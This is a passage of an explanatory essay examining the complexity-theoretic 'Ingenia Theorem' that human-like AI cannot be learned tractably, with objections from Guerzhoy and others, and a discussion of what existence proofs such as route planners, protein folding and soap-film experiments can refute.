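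When Ann and Bo can open the safe, a good program exists, so M's guarantee applies. The probability that all 500 runs fail to find one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A program with 55% accuracy will get about 5,500 labels right, give or take about 50, and will almost certainly pass. When the safe needs all five people, no program within the limit does better than a coin toss, so whatever M produces, each of the 500 programs will get about 5,000 labels right, and the best about 5,150. The probability that any of them passes 5,250 is about one in 7,000.

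The procedure therefore gives the right answer more than 99% of the time in either case. Larger inputs need more runs and more tests, but both numbers grow only polynomially, because δ(n) and ε(n) shrink no faster than a fixed power of n. The whole procedure is therefore fast if M is. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, given the assumption about randomised methods, so no fast M can exist, which is the Ingenia Theorem.

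The procedure uses only M's output, regardless of how M works, so a single theorem can cover neural networks, every other current technique and any future one. The proof also requires M's success to be non-negligible, because if M's programs beat chance by only 1/2ⁿ, detecting the advantage would take about 4ⁿ tests.

But the procedure trains M on examples about a safe, not about people, so M must be able to learn from any distribution that a fast program can generate. The paper's appendix therefore requires M to work "regardless of the distribution" (quoted in Guerzhoy, 2024). Guerzhoy objects, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, that human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution.

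### The limit on program size

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce K as the memory Dr. Ingenia has available, and they remark that she can always buy more. In the example of the safe, buying more would solve her problem. Whichever rule governs the safe, the label depends only on whether some fixed selection of the 50,005 input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Hirahara points out that such a formula is easy to find by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The unknowns are whether each input bit belongs to the selection. The method takes roughly n³ steps, or about 35 hours at a billion steps a second. The formula predicts the labels well, but writing it down takes about 50,005 bits, twice the limit.

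In all of Hirahara's hard cases, a fast and accurate program is easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether a much smaller one would work as well. Knowing all the passwords wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know the smallest group that can open the safe.

A formula of this kind needs only about one bit for each bit of input. The limit in the hard cases must therefore be lower, or the formula would fit. For Dr. Ingenia, this means the proof covers only programs shorter than the description of a single situation. Real AI systems are much larger than that. The image classifier that van Rooij and colleagues cite as an example of a large model has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, while each picture it receives consists of about 150,000 numbers.

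Some limit on size is reasonable, because a program with unlimited room could simply memorise its examples. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the mathematics behind this in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, including a version of Occam's razor under which a short rule that fits the examples is unlikely to do badly on new ones. But the rule only has to be short relative to the number of examples. If a 50,005-bit formula fits a million examples, it will almost certainly be right on at least 96% of new ones.

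In the chance case, Hirahara's result also covers programs that exceed the limit by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Hirahara calculates that raising this factor to 1.01n would show that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average. That would be a major discovery, and Goldberg and colleagues still listed the question as open in October 2026.

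AI-by-Learning is probably intractable for large programs as well, but the argument needs a stronger assumption. Goldberg and colleagues explain that learning from every distribution that a fast program can generate is intractable if certain conjectures in cryptography hold. For example, the situation could be a message and the behaviour one bit of its encryption under a good cipher. A short program containing the key always gets that bit right. If someone without the key could learn from examples to predict it noticeably better than chance, the cipher would be insecure. So the learner can't discover the rule in this case, and more memory doesn't help.

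This version assumes more than P ≠ NP, because secure ciphers require problems that are hard on typical instances, but it gives van Rooij and colleagues a theorem about programs of realistic size. The theorem has to allow for behaviour such as responding to events by encrypting them, which people don't normally do. Goldberg and colleagues add that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have fast methods.

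### Inevitability and decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly target the claim that human-like AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says engineers are bound to find such a system must have a search procedure that reliably finds it in a realistic time, and that the theorem rules out any such procedure. If the theorem applied to human data, this would be a good answer to a company that claimed to have a guaranteed method. But most forecasts don't rest on a guarantee. Someone can confidently expect chess programs to keep improving without knowing a procedure that is certain to find a better one.

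Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a much stronger conclusion, that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The theorem does not establish this probability, because it shows that every fast learning method fails on some distributions, but not how likely a given method is to succeed on a particular one. They also extend the conclusion to human-level AI, which the theorem does not cover because AI-by-Learning tests only for human-like behaviour.

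Van Rooij and colleagues have to explain why many existing systems seem human-like, and they call these systems "decoys". They reason that any real system comes from either a fast procedure or a slow one that somebody cut short, and that neither can have solved an intractable problem. They conclude that the system must make a great many errors and miss even the theorem's low standard.

That standard makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes the claim about decoys extreme, because a system that falls short of it is hardly more human-like than one that picks its behaviour at random. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, and they cite several studies in which stricter tests revealed differences between AI systems and people. But finding differences is much easier than showing that a system does no better than chance,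 and only showing that would confirm what they infer from the theorem. Their explanation also makes the claim hard to refute, because they can dismiss any test that a system passes as too lenient.

They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, each of which has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also think that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. If engineers could build all the pieces and join them together quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem excludes. This argument is valid if the theorem applies, but it doesn't show whether the problem is building the pieces or joining them. Engineers might build excellent pieces and get stuck only when they tried to combine them. Massive modularity has a similar problem with finding the right set of modules.

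Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that psychologists should give up what they call "makeism", the belief that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also believe that no one can explain cognition without building it. An early example is Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Van Rooij and colleagues want psychologists to keep using computer science to state theories precisely and to check whether a mind could carry them out, but without trying to build one. This could be good advice even if the theorem had no bearing on AI, because someone can copy a thing successfully without understanding it.

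### Restatements since 2024

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the six authors, have since repeated the argument in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* for psychologists considering replacing human participants with AI systems. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The theorem doesn't support this comparison, because it describes how the work grows as situations become more complex but doesn't identify any level of complexity at which the work would take longer than the sun's remaining five billion years or so.

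By 2026 they had made other claims more careful, though they kept the remark about the sun. A draft of the article says that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. The later version says that AI systems can't realistically do so in a way that is both reliable and domain-general. The draft also denies that machine learning will ever yield a tractable account of abilities such as reasoning and planning, while the later version says there is no good reason to expect one. The new wording is easier to defend, because a worst-case theorem can remove a reason for confidence without showing that failure is certain.

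In a footnote to the draft, van Rooij and Guest concede that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", which the 2024 paper did not. They maintain that the Ingenia Theorem rules this out only across domains in general. But the definition of AI-by-Learning doesn't mention domains. It treats every situation as a string of bits, whether that describes a chess position or a family quarrel, and the hard cases in Hirahara's proof are about as narrow as a task can be. Any distinction between narrow and general abilities must therefore come from outside the theorem.

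They also argue, independently of the theorem, that a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly might explain nothing about how people think. Similarly, people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the moon's gravity. The argument is correct, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can build such a system.

Van Rooij and Guest argue that AI can't automate cognitive science, because finding good theories of the mind is intractable. They accept that this limits human scientists too, since doing science is a form of thinking, and they conclude that good science has to be slow. But if the limit applies equally to people and machines, it gives no reason to expect machines to be worse than people at finding theories.

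## Whether the theorem is about human behaviour

The Ingenia Theorem rules out any fast learning method that works on every distribution a fast program can generate, but Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour. Guerzhoy based an objection on this gap in 2024 and published a revised version in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. He accepts the proof that systems like today's language models can't learn certain functions, even though a fast program can generate examples of them. But he argues that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of those functions.

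### Where the meaning changes

Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for the distribution throughout, but it doesn't mean the same thing throughout:

| Stage of the argument | What D stands for |
|---|---|
| Informal problem | How people may behave in the situations they may face |
| Formal problem | Any distribution of situations and behaviours from which the engineer can draw examples |
| Proof | The examples in an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance |

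In the informal version, D comes from the computations in one person's head, or in the heads of a finite group of people. The formal version drops this condition, so D need not involve people. The proof then takes an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, such as the office safe, and feeds its examples to the learning method M. At this step the argument stops being about human behaviour. If M were guaranteed to work only on human behaviour, it could return nonsense when given examples about a safe. That failure would be no evidence about who can open the safe, so the proof would not reach a contradiction.

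Hardness proofs often start, legitimately, from an unrelated problem. A theorist can prove that Settlers of Catan is hard by starting from a problem that has nothing to do with board games, as long as the reduction produces legal Catan positions. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would likewise have to produce distributions of human behaviour, and this proof does not.

Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on the human distribution in particular. Even if each fast method fails on some distribution, it doesn't follow that they all fail on the human one.

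### Bright pictures and dark ones

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to image classification. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are their labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, the formal problem stays the same. So if the proof showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable.

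The image classifier that van Rooij and colleagues cite as an example of a large model learned from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 2012. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. In one standard test, the classifier then chose the right category out of 1,000 for 62.5% of new photographs. Random choice would have succeeded 0.1% of the time, and AI-by-Learning requires only a tiny improvement on chance. Because people supplied the labels, ImageNet is also a record of human behaviour, though a narrow one.

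Guerzhoy's other example is even simpler. A picture's label is "bright" if its average brightness is above some fixed level and "dark" if it isn't. A learner can compute each example's average and set a threshold between the brightest dark picture and the darkest bright one. After 1,000 examples, it will mislabel at most about one new picture in a thousand. But the formal problem is again unchanged, so by the same reasoning this task would be intractable too.

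Van Rooij and colleagues might accept part of the conclusion about ImageNet, because they extend their theorem to human perception as a whole, but nobody could accept the conclusion about brightness.

### Whether growing inputs save the argument

Van Rooij and Guest did not address this objection in the body of their 2026 article, which restates the theorem for psychologists. But the 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues contains material for an answer. They allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice when situations are trivially simple, but insist that the resources required become astronomical at the complexity of real life. They could reply that ImageNet is one task with pictures of one size, so learning it doesn't refute their theorem, just as planning a ten-city tour doesn't refute the hardness of the travelling salesman problem.

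This reply is fair for ImageNet but not for the brightness example, because the threshold method works on pictures of any size and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

The reply also makes the theorem harder to apply to people, because they deal with situations of limited size too. If photographs are too simple to count, we need to know at what size the difficulty starts, and the theorem doesn't give one. The 2012 network received each picture as about 1.2 million bits, which is roughly the size of a single glance if each of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve carries one bit. The photographs are therefore hardly trivial, though human situations may well be larger, since a conversation is much longer than a glance.

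Counting situations can also make a small failure rate sound enormous. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much it improves. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations of 100 bits. A program that failed on one in a million of them would be wrong in more than 10²⁴ situations, and this count grows exponentially with the number of bits. But if all situations were equally common, the program would still be right 99.9999% of the time, and only that percentage matters for AI-by-Learning.

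### Defining human-like behaviour

If the theorem said "the human distribution" instead of "any distribution", it would be false on van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions. They assume that some program produces human behaviour, so a very fast learning method exists that ignores the examples and prints that program, provided K leaves room for it. Nobody knows which program that is, but "intractable" means that no fast method exists, known or unknown. Fortnow's remark that a single instance has no meaningful complexity applies to minds as well as to Facebook's network.

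A repaired theorem therefore has to cover a family of human-like distributions varied enough that no single fixed answer works for all of them. Guerzhoy considers the need to define this family mathematically a fundamental barrier. The definition has to be narrow enough to exclude safes and brightness, yet broad enough that a reduction can encode a hard problem in distributions that meet it. "Generated by a fast program" is precise, and it is true of people if the tractable cognition thesis is right, but it does not exclude the safe.

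Guerzhoy mentions one possible standard for language, though he doubts that every sceptic would accept it. Under this standard, a system is human-level if people can't tell its language from human language in any context, including conversation, even when experts check its knowledge and reasoning. Engineers could run that test, but using it in a proof would require a mathematical description of the human judges.

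The proof by van Rooij and colleagues needs a mathematical description of people, which a complete theory of the mind would supply. But they hold that every theory of what the mind computes is and will remain conjectural, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions. They also say that nobody knows how to produce human-level perception, reasoning or language by computation. They may be right on both points, but then they don't have the description their proof needs either.

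### Ciphers with pen and paper

Another possible repair is to prove that some part of human behaviour is hard to learn. Deliberate calculation looks like the best candidate. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people can in principle compute any computable function with pen and paper. Someone could therefore encrypt messages by hand, and a secure cipher would be as hard to learn from a person as from a machine.

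Guerzhoy objects to repairs of this kind because the hard part is difficult to define. If it means people carrying out arbitrary procedures without mistakes, the people no longer matter and the theorem is again about arbitrary procedures. If it means what people do when they try to carry out such procedures, their mistakes matter greatly. For example, one step in unlocking a share of the safe's secret is to work out whether an odd or even number of about 5,000 selected bits are 1s. Each slip flips the answer, so a person who slipped on average once per thousand bits would be right only about 50.002% of the time. Careful people would check their work, but the hard cases in the proof require perfect labels and grow without limit.

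It also matters where the key is. If the situation includes the key and the instructions, the learner only has to learn to follow instructions, and the security of the cipher is no obstacle. If the key is in somebody's head, the learner can't discover it, but neither could another person, so this failure doesn't make a program less human-like. Moreover, under AI-by-Learning, any behaviour that people might show in a situation is acceptable, and people with different keys would encrypt the same message differently. If nearly any string of letters is the encryption of the message under somebody's key, nearly any string is acceptable.

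In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow models machine learning as producing distributions whose probabilities are feasible to compute. He applies this to pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such a model, if it fits the generator's output as well as possible, has to treat that output as almost perfectly random. Trained on one person's encrypted diary, it would write gibberish that resembles the encrypted text. It would fail a test that required the exact text, but a reader without the key could not quickly tell the imitation from the encrypted diary. Whether that is a failure to be human-like again depends on the missing definition of "human-like".

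Even a clear and provably hard part of human behaviour might not make AI-by-Learning intractable, because the problem's very low standard applies to a program's average success over all situations. In the earlier example, random choice succeeds 1.56% of the time. If greetings made up 1% of situations, a program that handled them perfectly and chose at random everywhere else would succeed about 2.55% of the time. That gain is almost a hundred times the margin that was enough in the example. So the hard part would have to include practically everything people do. Although the low standard makes the theorem impressive for arbitrary distributions, it makes a version about people much harder to prove.

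### Inductive bias and No Free Lunch

Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The brightness learner's bias is extreme: it uses only average brightness, so it learns its brightness task almost at once but could never learn to tell cats from dogs. The 2012 image classifier looked for the same small patterns all over a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. It would have been a poor choice for photographs with shuffled pixels, for much the same reason that LeCun's infant would never learn to see properly.

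Without any such preference, learning from examples does no better than guessing on unseen cases. David Wolpert proved a precise version of this in 1996, one of the results known as the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose each situation is described by three bits and has a yes-or-no label. There are eight situations and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for labelling them. If a learner has seen the labels of six situations, four rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner guesses for those two, it will be right about both under one of the four rules, about one under two rules, and about neither under the last. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as guessing at random. The same calculation works for any number of bits and any learner, provided every possible rule counts equally.

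Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible rules, but nothing in the real world draws its rules that way, so the theorem does not prove that no general learner can exist. It also applies to children, and they do learn. Almost all possible rules have no pattern. For situations described by 100 bits, writing down a typical rule takes about 10³⁰ bits, which is more than a brain could hold. If brains generate human behaviour, then that behaviour cannot follow nearly any of the rules in the theorem's average.

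The Ingenia Theorem is more relevant than No Free Lunch, because its perfect cases involve only rules that short, fast programs can compute. With unlimited time and enough examples, a learner could master any such rule by trying every program up to the size limit and keeping one that fits. The Ingenia Theorem is that no fast method can do as well across all these rules. But the rules are far more varied than human behaviour, so a method whose bias suits people could succeed with people even if it failed with safes.

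For this reason, Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to account for the biases of particular learning systems. Van Rooij and colleagues could ignore them because, whatever a method's bias, they were free to pick a distribution that defeats it. They lose that freedom once the distributions have to be human-like, so they would have to show that no bias helps, not even one that engineers designed with people in mind.

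Experiments suggest that bias makes a large difference. Guerzhoy thinks that van Rooij and colleagues may be implicitly comparing language models with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting how often each short sequence of words has occurred. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, so a learner that had to see each one would never finish. Neural networks can generalise to sequences they haven't seen. Nayoung Lee and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network of the type used in language models could learn three-digit addition from a few thousand of the roughly one million possible sums when the digits of each answer were written in reverse order. It did considerably worse with the usual order. Reverse order suits a model that writes one digit at a time, because carrying starts from the right.

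In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim, made by Noam Chomsky and others, that language models learn impossible languages as readily as real ones. They trained small models on ordinary English and on altered versions, some with scrambled word order and some with grammatical rules that depend on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, though the gap was small for the subtler alterations. This is modest evidence that the models' learning bias happens to suit human language, but not that it suits human behaviour in general.

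### Whether the idealisations give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues have one more line of defence, their claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. If that were true, it wouldn't matter that her task is artificial. But several features of her task make it harder than the real one:

| Feature of Dr. Ingenia's task | Effect compared with real engineering |
|---|---|
| Her examples contain no errors or irrelevant material | Easier |
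| She only has to beat chance slightly, and only some of the time | Easier |
| She knows that a suitable program exists | Easier |
| Her method has to work whatever the distribution | Harder |
| Her program may have to be shorter than the description of one situation | Harder |
| She learns only from random examples of behaviour | Harder |

The argument fails because it requires her method to work on every distribution. A method that can't learn every distribution, even under ideal conditions, may still be able to learn human behaviour under worse ones. To establish a lower bound for the real task, van Rooij and colleagues would need a reduction from the idealised task to the real one, but they don't show how a method that learns human behaviour could be used to learn other distributions as well.

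In the formal problem, Dr. Ingenia's method receives only K and random samples from D. Real engineers can also choose which questions to put to people, ask for explanations, or reward a system for solving problems whose answers they can check. In some cases, such choices make the difference between a tractable problem and an intractable one. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 how to work out the rules of any finite-state machine, such as a ticket machine, in polynomial time by choosing which inputs to try and getting a counterexample after each wrong guess. Michael Kearns and Valiant then showed that learning such machines from random examples alone is at least as hard as breaking certain ciphers. Nobody knows whether such choices would also make human behaviour tractable to learn, but a proof that covers only random examples can't rule it out.

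The engineer doesn't know the human distribution in advance, so she would need a method that works for every distribution if she had to have a guarantee before she started. In practice she can try a method that suits what is already known about people, test the result on fresh examples, and try another if it fails. The proof itself relies on the fact that this test takes little computation.

None of this shows that learning a human-like mind is feasible. The brightness example shows only that brightness is easy to learn. Human behaviour might still belong to some natural family of distributions that is hard to learn, even if nobody can yet define that family. The data might also be inadequate, since much of what determines a person's behaviour, such as private memories and bodily feelings, is rarely recorded. And a method with the right bias might exist without anyone finding it. Guerzhoy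 doesn't expect a mathematical proof either way soon. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

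## What a working system can refute

A demonstration could settle the matter without a proof, because the claim that nothing can do a certain task is false if even one thing does it. An argument of this kind, an existence proof, has two steps:

1. This system does task T, in a range of situations R, within budget B.
2. So it is false that nothing can do T in R within B.

The logic is valid, but people often use it against a claim other than the one in line 2. For example, a delivery firm might have 300 parcels a day, 12 vans that take 25 each, and a program that spends ten minutes every night planning the routes. There are about 3 × 10³⁰³ ways to divide the parcels among the vans, and 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders in which each van could make its stops. Finding the shortest routes is NP-hard, since with a single van it is the travelling salesman problem. To check the program, the firm also calculates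 a distance that no set of routes could beat, which is much easier than finding the best routes. If that limit is 950 km on a typical day and the program's routes total 980 km, they are at most 3.2% longer than the shortest.

| Claim | Does the firm's success refute it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can plan good routes for this town in ten minutes | Yes |
| Nobody can find the shortest routes for this town in ten minutes | No, because the firm's routes may not be the shortest |
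| Nobody can plan good routes in ten minutes for any 300 stops, whatever the travel costs between them | No, because the firm has tried only its own town |
| No method finds the shortest routes for every list of stops in polynomial time | No, because this concerns lists of every size |
| Nobody could write such a program cheaply | No, because running a program doesn't show what it cost to write |

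### Task, range, budget and help

An existence proof succeeds only if the system does the same task that the sceptic called impossible. The firm plans good routes, while the hardness theorem is about the shortest ones. Protein folding is a real case of the same mismatch. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often in well under a second. Theorists have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. Cells do not do quite the same task, so their success doesn't show that they solve an NP-hard problem. Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* that the proof places the chain on a grid and includes shapes that are not possible in practice.

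To refute an intractability argument, a working system must also cover the same range of situations as the argument. Cells fold only a tiny fraction of possible proteins. *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, a physics paper, reports that artificial random chains generally don't find a unique folded shape. Natural chains do because billions of years of evolution have selected for reliable folding. Aaronson concludes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that if someone engineered a protein to represent a hard 3-SAT problem, there would be no particular reason for it to fold quickly. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) makes the general point that a device may quickly solve some or even many instances of an NP-complete problem and still be unable to solve them all.

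The delivery firm has a similar gap in its record. It plans routes on about 300 days a year, but a town with 40,000 addresses has more than 10⁷⁶⁵ possible sets of 300 addresses. If the program failed on one ordinary day in 100, the chance of 300 good days would be about 5%. A good year is therefore decent evidence about ordinary days, but not about lists of addresses chosen to make the program fail. Psychologists can likewise overgeneralize from a theory that handles a laboratory task. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt, 2024) says that a theory violates "cognitive scope" if one of its assumptions conflicts with how general the ability is.

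Limits on time and memory matter because almost any finite task is possible without them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) imagines two people who exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is sure the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a person would say next. A program that looked up its replies in the table would converse perfectly, so conversation of this length can't be uncomputable. But the table would be far too big for the observable universe, so it doesn't refute the claim that conversation takes too much time or memory.

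Real budgets can also leave out work done in advance. If the firm's program relies on a table of driving times between all pairs of addresses in the town, someone had to compute about 800 million entries. That work belongs in the budget, although the firm can spread it over years of deliveries.

Finally, the system must do the hard part itself. Suppose a dispatcher who has driven around the town for twenty years divides the parcels among the vans before the program starts. The program then only has to put 25 stops in order for each of the 12 vans. At a billion steps a second, even a method that takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps for n stops can find the best routes in about four minutes. This result doesn't refute the claim that no program can plan the town's deliveries, because the dispatcher did part of the planning. It still refutes the claim that nobody can plan them, even with a program's help,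 but the budget then has to include the dispatcher's twenty years. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine, failed this condition because a human player hidden inside it chose the moves.

### Soap films and growth without limit

*P=NP* (Bringsjord and Taylor, 2004) uses an existence proof to argue that P = NP. It starts from the NP-hard problem of connecting n points on a flat surface with the shortest possible network of lines, adding extra junctions where they help. If someone puts pegs at those points between two glass plates and dips the plates in soapy water, a film forms that links the pegs. Bringsjord and Taylor held that the film quickly finds the shortest network, and that a Turing machine can simulate ordinary physics without taking exponentially longer. They concluded that a Turing machine could solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

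They expected readers to object that the film might fail with more pegs, and replied that if it works for n pegs, it is "exceedingly hard to see" how it could fail for n + 1. They added that even if the laws of physics did make it fail at some size, it would be physically possible for it not to, and a second version of their proof needed only that possibility.

Aaronson bought two glass plates, some copper rods and liquid soap, and tested the claim with three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs the film usually found the shortest network, but not always, and it did worse with more. Dipping the same arrangement twice could produce different networks, and some of them didn't connect all the pegs. The film can get stuck in a network that no small change would shorten, as a rolling rock can get stuck in a crevice partway down a mountain. In an online discussion, a defender of the argument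 had offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap failed to find the shortest network. Aaronson published his results and declared himself the winner. A single failure was enough to refute the claim that the film always finds the shortest network.

Bringsjord and Taylor's argument would have been inadequate even if the film had never failed, because no series of experiments covers every input size n. Suppose a route planner takes n² + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for n stops. With 1,000 stops it takes 1,000,001 steps, and timing it on shorter lists would not distinguish it from a planner that takes n² steps. With 1,100 stops it takes about 10³⁰. A firm whose routes never exceed 1,000 stops could use this program indefinitely, and its records would not contradict a theorem that every planner takes exponential time.

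Finite tests still provide some evidence. Aaronson describes a dispute over a quantum algorithm that Edward Farhi and colleagues had simulated on random instances of an NP-complete problem. The running time seemed to grow polynomially, but most computer scientists were wary, partly because the instances had a size of at most 20. Farhi liked to answer that if the measured time had been exponential, no computer scientist would have predicted that it would eventually become polynomial. His reply is fair for slightly larger random instances. But other researchers then constructed 3-SAT problems on which a standard version of the algorithm provably takes exponential time, so the early measurements were a poor guide to the worst case.

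A theorem about growth can't contradict a finite system either. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a program from a person by exchanging messages. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of unlimited length, because it depends on human beings, whose capacity for conversation is finite. If a claim about minds concerns only the problem sizes that people deal with, a working system can refute it, though a hardness theorem alone can't establish it.

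### Which premise is false

When a system does something that an argument ruled out, at least one premise of the argument must be false, but the success doesn't show which. Bringsjord and Taylor recognised that anyone who accepted both their claim about the soap film and P ≠ NP could reject the assumption that computers can simulate physics efficiently. The mistake was in the claim about the film, as several people in the online discussion had already pointed out and Aaronson's experiment confirmed.

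Suppose an economist argued that delivery firms need the shortest routes to make money, that finding those routes is intractable, and that no firm can do anything intractable, so no delivery firm makes money. A single profitable firm refutes the conclusion, but its routes have to be examined to find out which premise was wrong. If they are usually 3% longer than the lower limit, the economist was probably wrong that a firm needs the shortest routes. If they match the limit exactly every day, the firm does find the shortest routes, and the economist was wrong to assume that the town's street map produces hard instances. The difference matters because a rival with better software could undercut the firm only if the firm's routes can be shortened.

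### Knowing that it works and knowing how

A working system also leaves open how it does the task. Philosophers of science distinguish "how-possibly" explanations of how something could happen from "how-actually" explanations of how it does happen. *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) argues that a how-possibly explanation establishes that something could be the explanation, while a how-actually explanation establishes that it is. Models only supply evidence for such claims.

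The economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model is a well-known example. Counters of two colours sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Large blocks of one colour form even when the rule allows counters to stay in mixed neighbourhoods. According to *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, the model shows that cities can become segregated even if their residents would prefer to live in mixed areas. It doesn't show that any particular city became segregated this way.

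An existence proof has nearly the opposite strengths. The firm's drivers know that good routes are possible because they drive them every day, but they may have no idea how the program finds them. They can guess, but Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, discusses an awkward consequence of valuing such guesses. If an explanation counts as possible whenever nobody can rule it out, then the less people know, the more possible explanations they have. A driver who knows nothing about the program might suppose that it copies last year's routes or that it tries random swaps, and both explanations would count as possible only because the driver hasn't checked how the program works.

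Two systems can behave the same way but work differently. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) criticises the practice in brain research of inferring a shared mechanism from matching behaviour. If an artificial network worked as the brain does, its output would match data from people, but a match doesn't imply that the network works that way. The paper compares two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Someone could tell the time from either, but couldn't learn how the cogs work by studying the chip.

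Guest and Martin also find that researchers apply the inference selectively. Researchers conclude that a network does what people do when its output matches human data, but rarely conclude that it doesn't when it mistakes a subtly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon. Instead, they usually try to improve the network.

However, shared mistakes are usually better evidence of similar methods than shared successes are. Two firms might plan equally good routes by quite different methods, but if both sent a van on the same pointless detour every Tuesday, their programs would probably have something in common.

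None of this weakens an existence proof about behaviour. A clockwork clock refutes the claim that nothing can keep time without electricity, however other clocks work. Guest and Martin's objection matters for claims about mechanism, such as the claim that no machine could reason the way people do. Van Rooij and colleagues, who include Guest, define AI-by-Learning entirely in terms of behaviour, so a program that met their standard would count, however little it resembled a brain.

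### Running a system and finding it

The firm's program runs in ten minutes, but mathematicians and programmers may have needed decades to develop its methods. In a footnote, Aaronson passes on the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that there might be an efficient program that converses as well as a person, but that finding it might take exponential resources. An efficient program could then simulate a human brain, but perhaps nobody could ever write it. Van Rooij and colleagues later tried to prove something very similar about learning from data.

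A finished system shows that something found it, but it only refutes the claim that no feasible search could do so if the search that found it met the same conditions, including the one about outside help. Suppose a burglar opens a lock with 100 on-off switches on the first attempt. The chance of doing this by luck is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the burglar almost certainly knew the setting, and the open door is no evidence of how long a search would take.

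Luck is harder to rule out when many others may have tried and failed. If a billion people each make one random guess at a lock with a billion settings, there is a 63% chance that at least one will open it. That person's success would show that a guess can work, but not that guessing is reliable. The same doubt applies to evolution, which as far as anyone knows has produced a human-level mind only once.

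### Moving the target

A sceptic can protect a claim from every existence proof by changing the task whenever a system succeeds. Aaronson complains that critics of AI often list things they say no program could ever do and, when asked what would follow if a program did them, list more. He prefers what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "sword-in-the-stone tests", which are tests that people supposedly can pass and computers can't.

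The philosopher John Lucas proposed such a test, based on Gödel's theorem, and Penrose elaborated it. Aaronson thinks Penrose then retreated from it. Penrose accepts that a computer might contain a list of all the right mathematical answers, but objects that it would have them only by chance and without understanding. Aaronson replies that if we have to look inside the machine to see whether it understands, there was no point in bringing in computability theory.

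Changing the task can be fair, since a test can turn out to be a poor measure of what people had in mind. Suppose a sceptic says that no program can plan the town's deliveries and, after a program has planned them well for a year, says that no program can plan them in snow. The new claim might be true. But the original argument was that route planning is NP-hard, which is a reason to doubt that the program always finds the shortest routes but no reason to expect trouble with snow. The sceptic should admit that the old claim was false and give a new argument for the new one.

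People who believe in a system can avoid refutation too. They can treat every failure as fixable in the next version, or stretch a success to cover cases that nobody has tried, as Bringsjord and Taylor did with their extra peg. Guerzhoy recommends translating such claims into the precise language of the theory of computation. He admits that this loses some nuance, but thinks that a theory with too much nuance can become too flexible to refute. He says the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' argument could be identified because they stated the argument formally.

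The two sides in the delivery dispute could agree on terms before the next test. For example, the program might have to come within 5% of the lower limit on 95 days out of 100. An auditor would pick the addresses at random, and the program would have ten minutes on a specified computer with no help from the dispatcher. A sceptic whose argument is about growth would also have to name a size, such as 3,000 parcels, at which the routes will become bad or the planning slow. Otherwise the sceptic could dismiss any success by saying the test had too few parcels.

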